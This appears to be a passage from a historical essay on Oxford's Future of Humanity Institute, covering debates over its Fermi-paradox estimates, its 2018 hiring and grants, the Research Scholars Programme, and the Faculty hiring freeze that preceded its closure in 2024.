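The most serious objection is that the paper's conclusion is built into its assumptions. A fraction cannot be greater than 1 but can be arbitrarily close to 0, so a wider range for *f*l mostly adds scenarios without aliens. If chemists thought of a new way for life to start, life should seem more likely, but someone who treated the idea as one more source of uncertainty could end up estimating that life is less likely.

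The results depend heavily on this choice. If *f*l had the same range as *f*i, from 0.001 to 1, the average galaxy would have 10⁻⁸ civilisations even with every factor at its lowest value. The observable universe has at least several hundred billion galaxies, so it would still contain thousands of civilisations, and the 38% chance of being alone in the universe would disappear. The chance of being alone in the galaxy would fall by about half, to roughly one in four, so an empty galaxy would still be unsurprising.

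Sandberg accepted that the work was "armchair astrobiology" but defended the wide range. The time available for life to start is uncertain by about three orders of magnitude. The suitable volume is uncertain by more than 20 orders, because life might need a whole ocean or only small pockets of salty water in ice. The rate could vary by more than 100 orders, because the first system able to copy itself may have needed a long sequence of parts in the right order, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. Nobody knows how long the sequence had to be or how many sequences would have worked. He said anyone who claims to know that a factor is 0.1 should give a range or a reason.

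Sandberg also pointed out that the random draws from published estimates do not use this model and still give a substantial chance of an empty galaxy. This is a good answer for the galaxy but a less convincing one for the whole universe, since most published values of *f*l are between 0.001 and 1 and only five are lower, ranging from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻⁵. His position is reasonable as a description of ignorance, but it makes the 38% figure much less secure than the basic point about averages.

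### Evidence from Earth's history

Life's early appearance on Earth may not mean that life starts easily. Intelligence took about four billion years to follow, and Earth may stay habitable for complex life for only about another billion. If evolution is usually that slow, only planets where life began early will produce intelligent observers. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, allowed for this effect and found that their estimate of how easily life starts depended mainly on the prior, and that the early start was compatible with life being arbitrarily rare.

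Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, avoided part of this problem. He compared two extreme hypotheses, that life on a planet like the early Earth starts quickly or that it starts very slowly, and calculated how much better the first predicts the dates. When life appears early enough, the odds in favour of a quick start are at least *T*/2*t*, where *T* is how long Earth is habitable and *t* is the time before the first evidence of life. With *T* at 5.3 billion years and *t* at 0.94 billion, based on undisputed fossils, this gives 2.8 to 1. Using disputed carbon traces from 4.1 billion years ago instead raises the odds to almost 9 to 1. Kipping found odds of only 3 to 2 that intelligence is rare.

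A newer estimate dates the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago. Using this date, Kipping (2025) raised the odds to 13 to 1 in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*. He warned that the date may be wrong and that planets like the early Earth may be rare.

Kipping's result is a problem for the FHI calculation, which treats life as about equally likely to start almost everywhere or only rarely. Odds of 13 to 1 would reduce the probability that life starts only rarely from about 50% to 7%. If nothing else changed, the prior probability that we are alone in the observable universe would fall from 38% to roughly 5%. The authors could reply that the evolution of intelligence is just as uncertain. Sandberg had explained that they used the narrow range of 0.001 to 1 for *f*i as a simple illustration, and that the true uncertainty might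 also span 100 orders of magnitude.

Two of them developed this idea with their FHI colleague Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who had begun a model of the paradox in 2017. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) considered four steps: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction, and intelligence. They let the average time for each step be anything up to 10¹⁹ years. Before they used any dates, their model gave an 18% probability that intelligence has a better than 1% chance of evolving while Earth is habitable. With the dates, that probability fell to 0.03%.

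The dates can rule out very fast steps but not very slow ones, because everyone who exists to study a step will find that it happened in their own past, however unlikely it was. The conclusion therefore depends on how slow the model allows the steps to be. In a version with three steps, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues would have had to limit the average time for each to about 40 billion years to get even a 10% probability that intelligence has a better than one in ten chance of arising. They considered such a limit unrealistic. They also listed discoveries that would change their minds, such as a second, independent origin of life.

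Mills and colleagues disagree with the assumption behind such models, which goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter in 1983. Carter reasoned that humans appeared late because evolution had to get through one or more "hard steps", each unlikely to happen within the lifetime of the Sun. Mills and colleagues suggest that there may have been no hard steps. Animals and humans need enough oxygen and other conditions that the early Earth lacked, and may have appeared fairly soon after those conditions developed. A step that seems to have happened only once may have happened several times, with the other lineages later dying out. Mills and colleagues offer this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have disproved Carter's model.

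Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version in which the last two steps had to wait for oxygen. More than 60% of the probability still fell on rates at which intelligence has less than a one in a trillion chance. That weakens the objection, although this result also comes partly from allowing extremely slow steps. Geologists and biologists are more likely than statisticians to settle the matter, by finding out what each step required.

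The self-indication assumption, which some philosophers accept, poses a more direct problem for the reassuring conclusion about the Great Filter. Under this assumption, people should favour theories on which more observers exist, so our own existence is evidence that intelligence is common. Something else must then explain the empty sky, and a filter in our future becomes more likely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption would greatly undermine their result. They set it aside because it also makes an infinite universe almost certain before any astronomical observations, and supports any bizarre theory that includes enough observers.

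Some researchers have continued to reason in the older way since the FHI paper. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, start from optimistic assumptions about life and intelligence and infer that civilisations last at most about 5,000 years. They present this as an upper limit that holds only if intelligent life is common, and Sandberg, Drexler and Ord say nobody knows whether it is.

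Other civilisations could also exist in the galaxy without anyone on Earth having heard from them. Mills and colleagues report that most SETI researchers see no puzzle in the lack of signals, because those researchers have searched so little of the sky. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) calculates the chance that humanity would have received a signal by now. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median was below 42%, and below 6% if planets typically need about 4.5 billion years to produce a species capable of spaceflight, as Earth did.

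## New staff, new money and what became of the expansion

In June 2018, FHI was trying to fill several kinds of post. According to the EA Newsletter of 16 June, hiring would be "a big thrust" for the institute in June and July. In July FHI won an award of up to £13.4 million, much of it for new staff. The Faculty of Philosophy froze hiring in 2020, and FHI never spent a large part of the money.

### Vacancies and staff numbers

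Without FHI's own update for the quarter, there is no dated record of who joined or left between April and June. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) includes a photograph of nine people from the Governance of AI Program, among them Ben Garfinkel, Jade Leung, Carrick Flynn and Tanya Singh. The caption refers to the programme's launch in 2017 and gives no start dates, so it doesn't show who was new in spring 2018.

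The vacancies are better documented. FHI was entering "a period of rapid expansion", according to the notice for a senior administrator that the Future of Life Institute circulated in early April. The administrator would run the day-to-day, non-academic side of both FHI and the Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford research centre. FHI also wanted two full-time project managers, one for its new Research Scholars Programme and one for the governance team, and the EA Newsletter still listed both vacancies on 7 August. FHI offered the project managers three-year contracts, but only two years to research fellows in AI safety and macrostrategy, whose posts it advertised some time after 1 March.

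The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its early years and, by Sandberg's account, peaked at around 40 staff just before the pandemic. Headcounts are scarce, and there is none for spring 2018, so it is unclear exactly how much of this growth came later. FHI reported in mid-2017 that it had secured 50% more office space, but by October 2019 its offices were at their most crowded, and Sandberg remembered research meetings with standing room only.

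### The Research Scholars Programme

According to Sandberg, FHI started the Research Scholars Programme because it was dissatisfied with its many applicants, who often had narrow interests and did not want to connect their research with anyone else's. The programme would employ promising young researchers for two years so that they could learn to work more broadly. Owen Cotton-Barratt, the FHI researcher who led it, invited people who were curious about questions such as whether AI or biotechnology is more likely to transform the world within two decades, and how the existence or absence of intelligent aliens would affect us.

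The launch date given in Timelines Wiki, 29 June 2018, is too late, because FHI was already accepting applications when the EA Newsletter went out on 16 June. According to another entry in the same issue, the advertisements were still to come that month, so recruitment had probably only just begun. Applications closed on 11 July. The first scholars seem to have started that autumn, since they finished their two years in autumn 2020.

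About 150 people applied. In early August, before FHI had announced its choices, the EA Newsletter reported an "overwhelming number of excellent applicants". Nine people started, or 6% of applicants. The next round was more competitive, with ten starters from about 250 applicants. A few people turned down offers, so the chance of getting one was slightly higher than the share who started.

The fullest description of the scheme, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme*, dates from about 2021, so some details may differ from the first year. FHI wanted people early in their careers who had many ideas and did not yet know which to pursue. It advised anyone with a settled long-term topic to consider a PhD instead. Applicants did not need much research experience, but they had to propose two projects and explain their biggest concerns about each. Those who got in were free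 to drop both projects.

FHI paid scholars a salary based on experience and let them decide how to spend most of their time. They could do six-week projects with a supervisor and, in the second year, a larger project of three to six months. An adviser met each scholar every two weeks. Everyone had to do some research, but scholars could also advise governments, run workshops or write software. They were meant to choose their work by thinking first about its long-term consequences.

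Scholars co-wrote a 2019 paper on the risk that training produces an AI system whose goals differ from those its developers intended. They also contributed to a study in *Science* of how well public health measures reduced the spread of COVID-19 in 41 countries. FHI chose these examples from work it was proud of, so they are a poor guide to what a typical scholar produced.

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* covers ten people who were leaving the programme that autumn, eight of whom were willing to make their plans public. Three stayed at FHI. Cassidy Nelson was already acting co-lead of the biotechnology team, Chris van Merwijk joined the AI safety team, and Max Daniel became a project manager for the programme. Ondrej Bajgar had an offer to do a doctorate at Oxford, with an FHI affiliation, and Carina Prunkl moved to the university's new Institute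 for Ethics in AI. Ashwin Acharya became an analyst at a research centre on emerging technology, and Xavier Tierney went to study economics at the London School of Economics. Ozzie Gooen received $200,000 to run a new organisation, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute.

Ten is one more than the number who started in 2018, perhaps because someone from the second group left early. Most of the eight went on to work close to FHI's interests, as the institute had hoped. But selection was so strict that many of them would probably have found good positions anyway.

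In 2018 FHI also began to fund doctoral students at Oxford whose work was close to its own. Sandberg recalled that they included students of law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology. This let FHI bring in people from other disciplines without having to appoint them to posts in a philosophy faculty.

### The grants of 2018

FHI's most important funder by this time was Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation with close ties to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute*, the public record of the July 2018 awards, gives a total of up to £13,428,434 over three years, which was more than $17 million at the exchange rate of the time. The $12,250,810 at the top of the record is the part that Open Philanthropy had committed after a series of updates that ended in January 2021. The rest was conditional on successful hiring. At about $1.30 to the pound, the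 committed part comes to £9.4 million, or 70% of the maximum.

Even that was a large sum for FHI. Sandberg's figures imply that the Oxford Martin School, the insurance company Amlin and private donors had given it a total of about £4.2 million between 2005 and 2016. The full award would have paid for about £4.5 million of work a year, more than three times what FHI had expected to spend in 2017. Sandberg wrote that the donation behind it was the largest in the Faculty of Philosophy's history at the time.

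Open Philanthropy explained briefly that the money was for work on AI risk, biosecurity and macrostrategy. The largest parts would pay for recruitment to Cotton-Barratt's programme and help FHI keep and attract people in biosecurity and AI governance. The condition about hiring is the closest thing to a reservation in the record. The record is not an independent assessment, because FHI staff reviewed the text before publication and Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, had been a research fellow at FHI in 2013 and 2014. That experience would have helped him judge the institute's work, but it also made him less of an outsider.

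The governance team won a much smaller grant of $270,000 from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). It was one of ten grants, worth $2 million in total, for research on artificial general intelligence and how to make it beneficial. According to the *FLI July 2018 Newsletter* (2018), Elon Musk had donated the money, and the topics included how to give research groups reasons to avoid a dangerous race. That was a central question in the agenda Dafoe was about to publish. FHI researchers had received $1.8 million in the first round, in 2015.

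In August the EA Newsletter also reported that Open Philanthropy had granted Oxford University £323,646 for research on global AI politics. The subject fits Dafoe's team, but the entry does not name a department.

### Hiring through a philosophy faculty

The condition about hiring mattered because FHI could appoint people only through the Faculty of Philosophy, a process Sandberg described as slow and rigid. FHI found it nearly impossible to hire senior people from outside philosophy, although much of the new money was for AI and biosecurity. It also struggled to appoint people without a conventional academic career, which Sandberg thought was especially unfair to minorities.

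Small grants were also hard to process. One administrator counted 308 emails, read or written, to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it, and jokingly made this a unit of work called "the Oxford". Bostrom had already complained in a 2018 poem of "thousand meetings, thousand emails, thousand rules", though he also credited the university with sheltering unusual ideas from ridicule.

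Sandberg thought FHI had caused some of its own difficulties. It had put too little effort into university politics, several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and kept the informal structure of a small group for too long. Bostrom remembered Singh working 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks at a time. He meant this as praise, but it also suggests FHI had too few administrators for what it was trying to do.

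FHI nevertheless kept recruiting. In a later notice, probably from 2019, it sought specialists in all its main areas and in newer ones, such as the moral status of digital minds. By then two groups of research scholars were working there. If Sandberg's figure of about 40 staff includes them, they made up nearly half of FHI at its peak.

The Faculty froze hiring and fundraising in 2020. FHI was especially vulnerable because nearly everyone was on a short contract. Sandberg defended these contracts as the only way to take a chance on unusual candidates in a university where dismissing people is "basically impossible". He estimated that FHI offered an extension to only about 30% of the people it hired. FHI therefore had to keep recruiting just to stay the same size, and under the freeze it lost lead researchers as well as many of its junior staff.

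The freeze seems to have been incomplete, at least at first. Scholars were still moving into FHI jobs in autumn 2020. In 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $3,121,861 over two years, through the university, for FHI's programmes for early-career researchers. Another $400,000, for administration and operations, went through an outside charity. There may have been exceptions, or the restrictions may have tightened over time. Timelines Wiki's claim that FHI expanded the Research Scholars Programme in September 2022 is harder to believe, since the institute was losing staff and could no longer update its website.

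GovAI, which had become FHI's largest team, left the university in 2021 to become an independent organisation. According to Sandberg, it left to escape the Faculty's restrictions and has been very successful since. Leaving allowed GovAI to hire again, but FHI lost the team when FHI could hardly replace anyone.

### The closure and the dispute over its causes

In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg called its last years a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". His first-hand account is detailed and often self-critical, but he warned readers that it is neither unbiased nor complete. In his history of the final years, he does not explain why the Faculty imposed the freeze.

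The Faculty may have had legitimate reasons for the freeze. Sandberg himself wrote that it had limited administrative capacity for hiring, and its officials may have been reluctant to take responsibility for dozens of people on temporary funding in subjects far from philosophy. These reasons would make the freeze more understandable, though not necessarily wise. They would not explain why it lasted until FHI closed, because the workload must have fallen as people left.

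Timelines Wiki attributes the closure to administrative disagreements and to controversies over FHI's research direction and affiliations. The first explanation matches Sandberg's account. On controversy, the same chronology lists Bostrom's public apology in January 2023 for an offensive email he had written in the 1990s. The apology came more than two years after the freeze began, so it cannot have been the original cause. It could have made the Faculty less willing to renew contracts later in 2023, but the dates alone do not show that it did.

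The case for blaming bureaucracy is therefore strongest for the period before 2023, when the Faculty's limits were clearly connected to the unspent grant. FHI could raise money for new researchers much faster than the Faculty could appoint them. Hiring a senior administrator in spring 2018 was sensible, but it could do little about a bottleneck outside the institute. Open Philanthropy listed research, training and recruitment as the purposes of its 2018 awards, and did not mention the Faculty office that would have to process the appointments. Sandberg concluded that long-term funding with few restrictions is worth more than a very large grant. FHI's experience supports him on the need for stability, but even flexible money would have been of limited use while the institute could not hire.
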